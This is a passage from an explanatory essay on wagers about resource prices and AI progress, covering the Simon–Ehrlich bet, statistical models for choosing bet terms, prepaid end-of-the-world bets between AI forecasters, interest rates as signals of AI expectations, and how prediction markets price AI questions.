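| 1989 | Chromium, nickel | Our World in Data |
| 1990 | None | Our World in Data |
| 2010 | Chromium, copper, nickel | Kirchner |
| 2011 | All except tin | GMO |
| 2024 | Chromium, copper (tungsten prices end in 2019) | Kirchner |

Grantham's end date was close to a peak in commodity prices. Reason's *Sliding Down the Super-Cycle* reports that a broad commodity index later fell by 50 per cent from its 2011 level. According to *A mea culpa for not recognizing the 2011 resource bubble*, Grantham eventually wrote that he had mistaken China's demand for a sign that resources were running out. He had criticised an arbitrary ten-year period, but the 31-year period he replaced it with was just as sensitive to its last year.

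Simon's defenders prefer longer series. The economist Mark Perry, quoted in *Julian Simon got lucky (or not)* (2010), thinks Simon was "more right than lucky" because real commodity prices fall over long periods. Perry later made the same case with an index covering 1934 to 2013. The index includes many commodities besides Ehrlich's five metals, so it tests Simon's theory better than it tests whether he was lucky in 1980. Desrochers and Geloso, who helped score the fifteen bets that Simon refused, instead defend him with long-run measures of human welfare.

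Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, agrees that Simon was lucky. But he argues that both men misunderstood what they were betting on, because prices show only how scarce one resource is relative to others. If Lawn is right, no choice of dates could have fixed the wager.

### Simon's timber bet

In 1996 Simon bet $1,000 against David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, that the real price of pine timber would fall over five years. Prices rose at first, and in 1997 Simon decided they would stay up and conceded. South later recalled, in a letter quoted in The New American's *Ridiculing Climate Predictions, Scientist Offers Bet to EPA*, that Simon "sent me a $1,000 check".

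Simon may have paid too soon. Some accounts say timber stayed above its 1996 price, but a forestry specialist at Mississippi State University Extension said around 2001 that pine prices had been falling since 1999 and were back near their mid-1990s level. US consumer prices rose about 13 per cent between 1996 and 2001, so an unchanged price would have been a real fall of about 11 per cent. Mississippi prices may have differed from those in the contract, so this doesn't prove Simon would have won.

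Simon turned a five-year bet into a one-year bet by paying early. Barnett also conceded early, but his milestones could not be undone once AI had reached them. A bet on an index that can fall again should run to its payoff date.

### Drift and volatility

A simple model shows why ten years of metal prices settle so little. Suppose the logarithm of a price changes by *m* a year on average (the *drift*), and that single years typically differ from this average by *s* (the *volatility*). After *T* years, the drift adds up to *mT*. If each year's surprise is independent of the others, the surprises partly cancel and add up to only about *s*√*T*. Therefore:

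Chance that the price has moved in the direction of its drift = Φ(*m*√*T* ÷ *s*)

Cashin and McDermott (2002), in *The Long-Run Behavior of Commodity Prices*, found that real commodity prices fell by about 1 per cent a year between 1862 and 1999, a trend they describe as completely dominated by variability. With an annual drift of 1 per cent and an annual volatility of 20 per cent, the chance that the price moves in the direction of its drift over ten years is Φ(0.158), or about 56 per cent. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value.

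If Simon expected the price to fall by 1 per cent a year and Ehrlich expected it to rise by 1 per cent, Simon would have given a lower price after ten years a 56 per cent chance and Ehrlich 44 per cent. A lower price would then favour Simon's view by a factor of only 1.3. Ehrlich presumably expected a faster rise. If he expected 5 per cent a year, he should have given a fall a chance of about 21 per cent, and the factor would be 2.6. The bolder forecast makes the bet more informative, even though the price is just as volatile.

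Simon thought a longer bet would help him much more than this. In 1994 he challenged the economist McCloskey, who doubted that anyone could forecast prices. Simon (1994), in *The Art of Forecasting*, says his advantage would be very slight over one year, offers odds of 51 to 49 over five years, and compares a longer bet to shooting fish in a barrel. In the model above, the bet would have to run for more than 1,000 years to give him even a 95 per cent chance of winning.

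Simon's confidence makes more sense if prices return to a trend after each shock, as his theory of shortages implies. Suppose the price at any time is typically 30 per cent away from its trend. The distance from trend then matters only at the start and end of the bet, however long it lasts, and the chance becomes Φ(*mT* ÷ (0.3 × √2)).

| Term | If shocks are permanent | If prices return to trend |
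|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52% | 51% |
| 5 years | 54% | 55% |
| 10 years | 56% | 59% |
| 25 years | 60% | 72% |
| 50 years | 64% | 88% |
| 100 years | 69% | 99% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable over ten years. Real metal prices probably fall somewhere between them, with very slow returns. VoxEU describes commodity "super-cycles", driven by waves of industrialisation, in which prices rise for roughly 10 to 35 years. A ten-year bet can fall entirely within one upswing.

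### Where to put the threshold

AI capability measures have had much more drift relative to their volatility than metal prices have. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Both sides expect further progress, so onlookers would learn nothing from a bet on whether the time horizon will rise. The bet's threshold has to lie between the two sides' forecasts.

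Suppose one side forecasts that the seven-month doubling will continue, and the other forecasts a doubling every four months. Starting from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the two forecasts reach about 130 and 770 hours after two years. Because the series grows by doubling, the fair midpoint is about 315 hours, which is the same number of doublings from each forecast. The ordinary average, 450 hours, would favour the side that expects slower progress.

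Each side also needs to say how far off its forecast could be. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9. Errors of that size at both ends of the bet would combine to 1.3 doublings, so 1.5 is a reasonable figure once some real uncertainty about progress is included. On these assumptions:

| Bet over two years | Chance on the slower forecast | Chance on the faster forecast | Bayes factor if it happens |
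|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon rises at all | 99% | almost 100% | 1.01 |
| The horizon passes 315 hours | 20% | 80% | 4.1 |

Moll and Imas forecast economic growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, while Amodei forecasts 10 to 15. An even-money threshold would be around 8.5 per cent, halfway between the midpoints of those ranges. MacAskill and Moll chose 15 per cent, the top of Amodei's range, which helps explain why MacAskill's side wanted odds of 4 to 1. If growth peaks at 11 per cent, Moll will win the bet even though his forecast was much further off than Amodei's.

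Rare harms have the opposite problem, because probably none will occur during a short bet. Suppose the concerned side gives a serious type of accident a 5 per cent chance each year and the sceptical side gives it 0.5 per cent. The concerned side then expects a year without an accident with a probability of 95 per cent and the sceptics with 99.5 per cent, so such a year favours the sceptics by a factor of 1.05. The factor rises to 1.6 after ten years without an accident and to 3 after about 24 years. An accident in the first year would favour the concerned side by a factor of 10, but even that side thinks one is unlikely. Bettors who can't wait decades should pick a milder and more common harm, provided both sides agree that it is related to the serious one.

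### Is ten years too long for AI?

A ten-year bet signed in December 2026 would end in December 2036. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, and Alexander gives AGI an even chance by 2034. If forecasts like these are right, the event being argued about could happen well before the bet ends. A result in 2036 would also come too late to help anyone who has to decide in 2028 how to regulate AI.

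In other subjects, bettors usually have the opposite worry. Henderson points out that someone who bets on the very long run may not live to pay or collect. Simon died in 1998, so he would not have seen the end of a 25-year bet.

The best term for a bet on a single event depends on when the two forecasts are furthest apart. Suppose one side gives some decisive change in AI a 30 per cent chance of happening each year until it does, and the other gives it 5 per cent.

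| Term | Chance by then, first side | Chance by then, second side | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| 3 years | 66% | 14% | 51 |
| 6 years | 88% | 26% | 62 |
| 10 years | 97% | 40% | 57 |
| 20 years | over 99% | 64% | 36 |

The gap between the two sides' forecasts is widest after about six years. Over a longer term, the second side also considers the change more likely, so its occurrence is weaker evidence for the first side. If the change happens within three years, it favours the first side by a factor of 4.6, but if the contract records only that it happened within ten, the factor is 2.4. If the change does not happen, the evidence for the second side grows with time, from a factor of 2.5 after three years to 21 after ten. Bettors therefore learn most if they record when the change happens as well as whether it does.

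Another argument against a ten-year bet is that tests saturate quickly. FrontierMath was nearly saturated in under two years, so a ten-year bet that relied on such tests might need five or more links, each adding its own error. Official statistics last much longer, which makes a longer term, like the seven years in MacAskill and Moll's bet, more practical.

### One long bet, several short ones, or several payoff dates

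Simon and Ehrlich could have made ten one-year bets instead of one ten-year bet. If price shocks are permanent, onlookers would have learned almost exactly as much about the drift in prices either way, because each yearly result would have favoured one side by a factor of only about 1.08. With yearly bets, they would have learned some of it sooner.

Short bets do worse when the measurements are noisy, because each new bet adds new errors. With the forecasts for METR's time horizon above, and an error of 1.5 doublings in every bet, two independent one-year bets would together multiply the odds in favour of the correct forecast by 1.6 on average. A single two-year bet would multiply them by 2.4, because the forecasts would be twice as far apart and the error would be the same.

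A chain of short bets lets the two sides replace a saturated test and set each threshold from their latest forecasts. A series of results is also harder to dismiss as luck than a single result. According to Meadows, the climate scientist James Hansen won a $100 bet on temperature within six months, when 1990 broke the record on all three measures. His opponent, Ellsaesser, thought Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his mind.

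In a chain of bets, the loser of one can refuse the next. Simon wanted a second bet after 1990, but he and Ehrlich never agreed on terms. Two people betting on AI could prevent this by signing the whole chain at the start, with a rule for setting each new threshold. For instance, each could publish a forecast every January, and the threshold would be the midpoint between the two. But a bettor could shift the midpoint by publishing a forecast they don't believe. To avoid this, a neutral third party could set each threshold, or the bettors could fix all the thresholds in advance.

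A contract with several payoff dates is simpler. The bettors could divide the stake equally between the ends of 2027, 2029, 2032 and 2036, each with its own threshold, so that no single date could decide the whole bet, as September 1990 did for the metals. A forecast of an explosion before 2029 would be tested early, while most of the stake would still be undecided for someone with a slower forecast. Because the four periods overlap, their results would provide less evidence than four independent bets. If shocks are permanent, for example, the changes over five and ten years have a correlation of 0.71 (the square root of 5 ÷ 10).

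Bettors should be wary of a contract that pays as soon as the index touches the threshold, because it can be much more likely to pay than one that depends on the index's final level. A price with no drift and an annual volatility of 20 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of being at least 50 per cent above its starting level after ten years, but about a 52 per cent chance of reaching that level at some point during them. The side that expects a rise should therefore offer very different odds for the two contracts. The difference is smaller for a record such as the best score so far, which can't fall unless the testers correct an old result.

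### The base date and averaging

Simon and Ehrlich made their bet after a decade in which commodity prices had soared. Giberson reports in *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* that the investor Paul Kedrosky tried later starting years. Simon would have won bets starting in all but two of the years from 1980 to 1993, and Ehrlich would have won those starting from 1994 on. The bet probably began when prices were high because that is when people argue most about scarcity. If prices tend to return to a trend, bets made during such arguments will favour the side that expects prices to fall.

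People argue most about AI after an impressive new model is released. Models don't lose their abilities, so there is less reason to expect a fall, but choosing a base date just before or just after a release can still decide a short bet. METR's estimate rose by 1.3 doublings between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is nearly nine months of progress at the seven-month rate. At that rate, 1.7 doublings are expected over a one-year bet, so moving the base date across the release would add or remove about three-quarters of the expected rise. Over a ten-year bet, the same move would change the expected rise by about 7 per cent.

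An employee of an AI company may know that a strong model is coming next month and prefer to sign today. Bettors can remove most of this advantage by averaging the measure over the year before they sign to get the starting value, and over the last year of the bet to get the final value. A model released a month before the end would then affect only a twelfth of the final average. Both averages should cover the same length of time, because a one-year average of a steadily growing measure lags about six months behind the current value, and equal lags cancel out. For a measure that grows by doubling, the bettors should average the logarithms.

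In 2005, the journalist John Tierney, a friend of Simon's, bet $5,000 on the average price of oil over the whole of 2010 (Tierney, Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2010). Oil was then about $65 a barrel, and his opponent, a Mr Simmons, expected the price to more than triple in five years. Simmons would win if the 2010 average was at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* reports that oil peaked at $145 in 2008, fell to $50, and averaged about $80 in 2010. Simmons would have lost at any of those prices. But if the threshold had been $100 and the bet had been settled on the price on a single day, he would have won at the 2008 peak and lost when oil reached $50.

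Averaging smooths out brief spikes and independent measurement errors, but it barely reduces the effect of lasting shocks. If shocks are permanent, one-year averages at both ends of a ten-year bet reduce the spread of possible results by less than 2 per cent. Our World in Data found that Simon would still have won the metals bet using annual average prices for 1980 and 1990. The low metal prices of 1990 lasted much longer than a year, so Ehrlich would have needed a different decade to win.

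## How can someone bet on a catastrophe that would prevent payment?

A bet can be settled only if both bettors are alive on the payoff date. A person who stakes $100 on AI killing everyone by 2030 loses the money if they are wrong and can't collect if they are right. No odds make the bet worth accepting, even for someone almost certain of the outcome.

Bettors have avoided this problem with a *prepaid bet*, in which the sceptic pays at the start and the concerned person repays a larger sum if the catastrophe hasn't happened by an agreed date. The concerned person can use the money before the catastrophe they expect, and the sceptic profits if it doesn't come.

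### Two bets on the end of the world

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms Caplan published, he wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he could not collect the money in that case. If either man dies before the bet is settled, his heirs take over his side.

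Yudkowsky's motive makes the bet hard to interpret. In 2016 he lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets. Partly as a joke, Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet against the end of the world, so that the world would survive if Caplan's winning streak continued. He warned readers that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

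Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a much larger bet in 2024. Colbourn thought AGI would arrive within five years and would then be about 90 per cent likely to end in doom. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the chance of human extinction at one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, raised in line with US consumer prices since April 2024. Grilo, who had come to prefer animal welfare to AI safety as a cause, planned to give the money to an animal charity.

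### When the concerned side gains

Suppose the concerned person receives *L* now and must repay *R*, in today's prices, after *T* years if the world survives. At a real interest rate *r* (the rate after inflation), *L* would grow to *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ by the payoff date. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe before then, the average repayment is (1 − *p*) × *R*. The concerned person gains only if the first amount is larger than the second, which means:

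*p* > 1 − *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ ÷ *R*

At 2 per cent interest, Caplan's $100 would grow to $129 in 13 years. That is 65 per cent of the $200 Yudkowsky would repay, so Yudkowsky gains only if the chance of catastrophe is above 35 per cent. Grilo's €10,000 would grow to about €10,750 in three years and eight months, so Colbourn gains only if the chance is above 46 per cent.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance, Caplan–Yudkowsky | Break-even chance, Grilo–Colbourn |
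|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 39% |

A higher interest rate lowers the break-even chance because money received now is worth more relative to a fixed repayment later. At 5.5 per cent, $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 without a bet. Caplan therefore described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

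The sceptic gains on average if the chance of repayment is above *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ ÷ *R*. Grilo assumed a 5 per cent return, the long-run average for global shares, so he needed to get back 60 per cent of the money owed on average, and he expected 90 per cent. Even someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of extinction by 2028 could have taken Grilo's side, provided they trusted Colbourn to pay. The median concerned participant in the 2023 study of cruxes put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and so by this test should have taken the sceptic's side of both bets.

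People with more moderate fears would want to repay less, but that would leave the sceptic little profit. At 2 per cent interest, someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within four years should repay at most $120 on a $100 loan (100 × 1.02⁴ ÷ 0.9). The sceptic would earn 4.7 per cent a year after inflation, which is a poor return on an unsecured loan to a stranger.

### Is it just a loan?

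Commenting on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the bet was fine as a way for two public figures to go on record.

If Sumner is right, the concerned person should compare the bet with borrowing elsewhere. Extinction cancels both debts, so the chance of extinction drops out of the comparison, and only the bet's own interest rate matters:

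Real interest rate of the bet = (*R* ÷ *L*)^(1 ÷ *T*) − 1

That is an annual interest rate of 5.5 per cent for Yudkowsky and 21 per cent for Colbourn. Anyone who can borrow at a lower rate for the same term, without putting up more collateral, would do better to take a loan than the bet, whatever probability they give to doom.

A commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn could have borrowed the money, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10 per cent interest. Even at that rate, he would have owed only about €14,200 in January 2028. But he also wanted publicity, and wrote that the bet would be a success if it led even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did.

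Colbourn also thought that a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. On that view, the bet was worth taking even with no chance of extinction, so his acceptance alone doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was. Another commenter complained that people who accept bad odds for the publicity make bets less useful as evidence of belief. The complaint is fair, though Colbourn separately put the chance that doom would cancel the debt at about 50 per cent, close to his break-even point.

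### Will the concerned side pay?

The sceptic has to worry about default. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Yudkowsky might become a less reliable borrower if he grew surer of doom, because he would have more reason to spend everything.

Locking up the repayment in advance would protect the sceptic but remove the concerned person's reason to bet. Putting €20,000 in a locked account so that Grilo would give PauseAI €10,000 would have been worse for Colbourn than giving PauseAI €10,000 himself and keeping the other €10,000. A house is better security, because the owner can still live in it or rent it out. Colbourn owned a rental house and offered to bet up to $250,000, but he had heard that a court might not enforce such a contract. He preferred to rely on his reputation.

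A later agreement used a conditional gift deed to try to address enforcement. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for $7,500 from Colbourn, adjusted for inflation and split into two instalments, due in July 2026 and January 2028. Colbourn owes each instalment only if more than a billion people are alive on its date. He could therefore owe nothing even after a disaster that left some survivors, whereas Grilo's terms would require payment if a single heir of Colbourn's survived. At 2 per cent interest, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of such a disaster averages about 30 per cent across the two dates.

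Money may also buy little that matters in the last weeks before a catastrophe, and someone who wants to prevent one needs the money years earlier. If AI instead makes everyone rich, the concerned person can repay easily, but the winnings will matter little to the sceptic. Colbourn expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived, so the debt seemed less burdensome to him than it would to most people.

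### What a refusal shows

In 2026 Colbourn accepted a third bet, taking $250 from Caplan and agreeing to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and that people who took doom seriously obviously would.

His argument has some force against a person who says extinction by 2030 is 90 per cent likely. At 2 per cent interest, that person should be willing to owe more than $1,000 in four years in return for $100 today. It has no force against someone who says 20 per cent. That person should refuse Caplan's terms because, like Caplan, they would expect the repayment to be worth more than the money paid now. Banks also don't offer most people large, long-term unsecured loans.

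Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent may have reason to keep their savings. They may care most about the other 10 per cent of cases, in which people survive and their money and reputation still matter, and heavy debt would hurt them in those cases. Refusing the bet shows that they see no profit in its terms, which is true of nearly everyone whose estimate is below the break-even probability, but it doesn't show that they are insincere.

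### Interest rates as a bet on survival

Anyone who buys a long-term bond is in a position like Caplan's, since they pay now and get their money back only if the world is still there. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates should therefore reveal what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save. People who expect to be much richer would like to spend some of their future wealth today. Both groups save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. In a simple version of the theory:

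Real interest rate ≈ *i* + *c* × *g* + *h*

Here *i* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *c* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With *c* = 2, a rise of 5 percentage points in expected growth should raise the interest rate by 10 points, and a 3 per cent yearly chance of extinction should raise it by 3 points.

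Real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same argument, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6 per cent that May. Real rates have risen since. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports that yield for ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds on 3 December 2026. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September was in real rates. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets might at last be adjusting to AI spending plans and their economic effects.

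The timing of earlier changes doesn't fit that explanation well. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the rise of about one percentage point in the long-run real rate since 2020. In the days around AI news, its four estimates of that rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so the results don't rule out a role for AI in the increase during 2026.

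*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. On the simple theory, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points, or else lowered expected growth by 0.049 points. Thirty lasting falls of 0.098 would add up to 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors' estimate started that high, so something else is probably affecting yields.

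Expectations of advanced AI might not raise interest rates, for several possible reasons. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's point that if AI leads to much better products, a dollar may buy more happiness later, which is a reason to save. Economists' models also give opposite results. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16 per cent. In Maresca's later model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

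Extinction creates the same problem for traders as for private bettors. A trader who foresees a company's bankruptcy makes money when everyone else finds out, but one who foresees extinction makes money only if other investors become frightened early enough for prices to move and for the trader to spend the profit. If the danger comes suddenly, other investors won't react in time, and bond prices may stay steady even if the best-informed traders are worried. Interest rates can still be useful evidence, because rapid growth or smaller disasters might come first and give traders a chance to profit. But even a large rise in rates wouldn't settle the dispute over AI risk, because the theory predicts one from either a boom or a catastrophe.

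### What a fixed index changes

In a bet on an index of AI measures, both sides can set aside their stakes at the start, and the winner collects before any catastrophe. Neither side has to lend to the other, so the sceptic doesn't have to trust someone who expects the world to end. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent can also find terms worth accepting.

Some existing bets pay out in outcomes that people survive. Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output falls by half, although the bet is void if either man dies first. In 2008 a reader gave Yudkowsky $10 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. That bet tests whether such an AI would kill everyone, not how soon it might arrive.

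The payoff date still has to come early enough. Suppose a concerned person stakes $100 at even money on a warning sign they consider 60 per cent likely. Their expected gain is $20. If they also think there is a one-in-five chance that a catastrophe would follow the warning before the payoff date, the expected gain falls to $8 (0.6 × 0.8 × $100 − 0.4 × $100). If they put that chance at one in three, the expected gain is zero.

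A bet on an index tests a warning sign instead of the catastrophe itself, so a person who expects AI to kill everyone without warning has no reason to make one and would do better with an offer like Caplan's.

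## Would a public betting market do better than a private wager?

Simon had to publish a challenge and wait for someone to accept it, and Annan and Lindzen never agreed on terms. A betting market avoids both problems because the exchange writes the contract and anyone who likes the price can trade at once with strangers. Default is also much less of a worry than in Colbourn's bets. If one trader pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the outcome is yes, and another pays 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is no, the exchange holds the whole dollar until the result is in.

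The price also moves with the news, whereas a private bet records only what two people thought when they made it. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a contract on whether the company would release Claude 5 that year fell from 95 to 90 cents on Kalshi, an American exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz used the price to gauge whether the government would destroy the company, which did not require anyone to have foreseen the dispute and written a bet about it.

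### How traders arrive at a price

Many exchanges use an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a yes contract are 1,000 at 44 cents and 1,000 at 46 cents, and the highest offer to buy is at 41 cents. Buying 2,000 contracts immediately would cost $900, an average of 45 cents each. A buyer could instead offer 42 cents and wait for a seller. On an unpopular question they may wait indefinitely, so an order book makes it easier to find a counterparty but doesn't guarantee one.

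Hanson's remedy was an *automated market maker*, a program that always offers to trade. It uses a cost function *C*, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) gives in this form, where *q*ᵢ is the number of contracts that traders hold on outcome *i*:

C(q) = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁ ÷ *b*) + e^(*q*₂ ÷ *b*) + …)

Price of outcome *i* = e^(*q*ᵢ ÷ *b*) ÷ (e^(*q*₁ ÷ *b*) + e^(*q*₂ ÷ *b*) + …)

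A trader pays the amount that the purchase adds to *C*. The market's sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger *b* makes each trade move the price less.

On a yes-or-no question with *b* = $100 and no trades yet, *C* is 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, and a contract on either side costs 50 cents. If a trader buys 50 yes contracts, *C* rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or $97.4. The trader pays the difference, $28.1, an average of 56 cents per contract, and the price of a yes contract goes up to 62 cents. If the answer is yes, the contracts pay $50 and the trader makes a profit of $21.9.

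*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader's profit under this rule is the difference between two logarithmic scores. Someone who moves the price from *p* to *p*′ therefore makes:

Profit if yes = *b* × ln(*p*′ ÷ *p*)

Profit if no = *b* × ln((1 − *p*′) ÷ (1 − *p*))

The ratios inside the brackets are Bayes factors. If the price of an intelligence explosion were at Erdil's 20 per cent and Kokotajlo bought until it reached his 50 per cent, he would gain 100 × ln 2.5, or $92, if the explosion came, and lose 100 × ln 1.6, or $47, if it didn't. This market maker therefore pays people according to how strongly the result favours their forecast over the previous one. A bet at fixed stakes does this only roughly.

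The program can lose money, which a sponsor has to cover. *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (2026) gives the maximum loss as *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is $69 in the example and would be $230 with ten outcomes. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that the sponsor can't go bankrupt even if the traders are perfectly informed. A foundation could therefore get a price on an obscure AI safety question for a known maximum sum, but funding the market wouldn't create expertise that nobody has.

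### The metals wager as a contract

A market can copy Simon and Ehrlich's sliding payment with a contract that pays in proportion to an index between a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*:

Payment = $1 × (Index − *L*) ÷ (*U* − *L*)

The contract pays nothing below *L* and $1 above *U*. For the metals, with bounds of 0 and 2, a price of 50 cents would correspond to no change in real prices. Ehrlich's group would buy 2,000 contracts for $1,000, and Simon would put up the other $1,000. If the index ended at about 0.635, each contract would pay about 32 cents, and the group would lose $365 in 1980 dollars, as it did in the actual bet. But if metals had risen tenfold, Simon would have lost $1,000 instead of $9,000. He would probably have welcomed this cap, but it would have removed most of the incentive for anyone who took Ehrlich's side because of a small chance of an enormous rise.

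The price of such a contract shows roughly what value traders expect, as long as they think the index will probably stay within the bounds. For METR's time horizon, the bounds should be in doublings. Suppose a two-year contract starts from 12 hours and pays nothing at 2 doublings and $1 at 8. A doubling every seven months would make it worth 24 cents, and a doubling every four months would make it worth 67 cents. A price of 45 cents would mean traders expect about 4.7 doublings, or roughly 310 hours.

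An exchange that lists only yes-or-no contracts can approximate the same payout by offering contracts at a series of thresholds. Someone who bought 20 contracts on the metals index, at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, each paying 5 cents if the index reached its threshold, would have collected on six of them, or 30 cents instead of 32. The differences between their prices also show how likely traders think each range is, which a single price can't. But this approach divides the trading among 20 contracts, and most questions about AI don't attract enough traders for one.

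### The AI markets of 2025 and 2026

Kalshi and Polymarket users trade for real money, which on Polymarket means cryptocurrency. Manifold users trade with play money. Metaculus users enter probabilities and earn scores without trading with each other, so Metaculus isn't a market. They need no counterparty, tie up no money, and risk only their position in the rankings.

| Site | Question | Probability |
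|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Will Anthropic release Claude 5 in 2026? | 90% (February 2026) |
| Polymarket | Will it do so by 30 April 2026? | 38% (February 2026) |
| Manifold | Will AI visibly break the trend in US growth, unemployment or productivity by 2028? | About 40% (2025) |
| Metaculus | Will Brundage beat Marcus? | 17% (January 2025) |

Real-money exchanges mostly prefer AI questions that settle within weeks or months, such as when a company will release a model, which company's model will top a public leaderboard at the end of the month, or whether a government will act against a developer. Exchanges earn money from trading, so they want contracts that many people understand and that settle soon. A contract on break-ins by AI systems would suit them badly because it would take too long to settle. Commercial exchanges are therefore likely to provide much better prices on which company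 is ahead than on whether any company's AI is safe.

Play-money sites cover more topics because anyone can write a question. In early 2025, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* linked to ten related questions, six of them about the AI Safety Clock, a symbolic measure of danger published by the business school IMD. The prices looked as if hardly anyone had traded. Traders gave the clock a 43 per cent chance of reaching 18 minutes to midnight by August and a 50 per cent chance of reaching 17 by September. Since a clock that reaches 17 has also reached 18, both prices can be right only if the clock had a good chance of moving the last stretch in a single month. All six prices lay between 43 and 55 per cent, about what someone with no opinion would say. The clock is also a poor index for a bet because the school sets it by judgement.

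A few people can set the price for odd reasons even on an active play-money question. On the Manifold question in the table, *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*, a bet of 50 units moved the price from 42 to 44 per cent, while one trader had a standing offer to bet 50,000 at 55. Another trader, already among the largest holders on the no side, said they planned to buy more out of spite after drinking four beers during an evening of college football. People make impulsive bets on real-money exchanges too, but mistakes cost more there, so careful traders have a better reason to correct them.

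### How accurate are the prices?

One result can't show whether a price of 70 cents was right, since an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten. The usual test is *calibration*, which checks whether about 70 per cent of the many contracts that traded near 70 cents paid out. With only 20 independent questions, the share that come true will often fall anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, even if the market is perfectly calibrated. It takes about 84 independent questions to distinguish a true rate of 70 per cent from one of 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, and AI questions are far from independent. A market's good record on elections or sport is some reason to trust it on AI, but there is not yet a long record of market prices on questions about AI risk that are slow to resolve.

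Evidence from individual cases is mixed. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8 per cent chance of winning their 2026 bet and a 2 per cent chance of winning the 2030 version. Both prices correctly implied that the pair would probably lose, and they were consistent with each other, because a pair who had lost by 2026 could not win by 2030. But Barnett had conceded both bets almost two years earlier, so the outcome was easy to predict.

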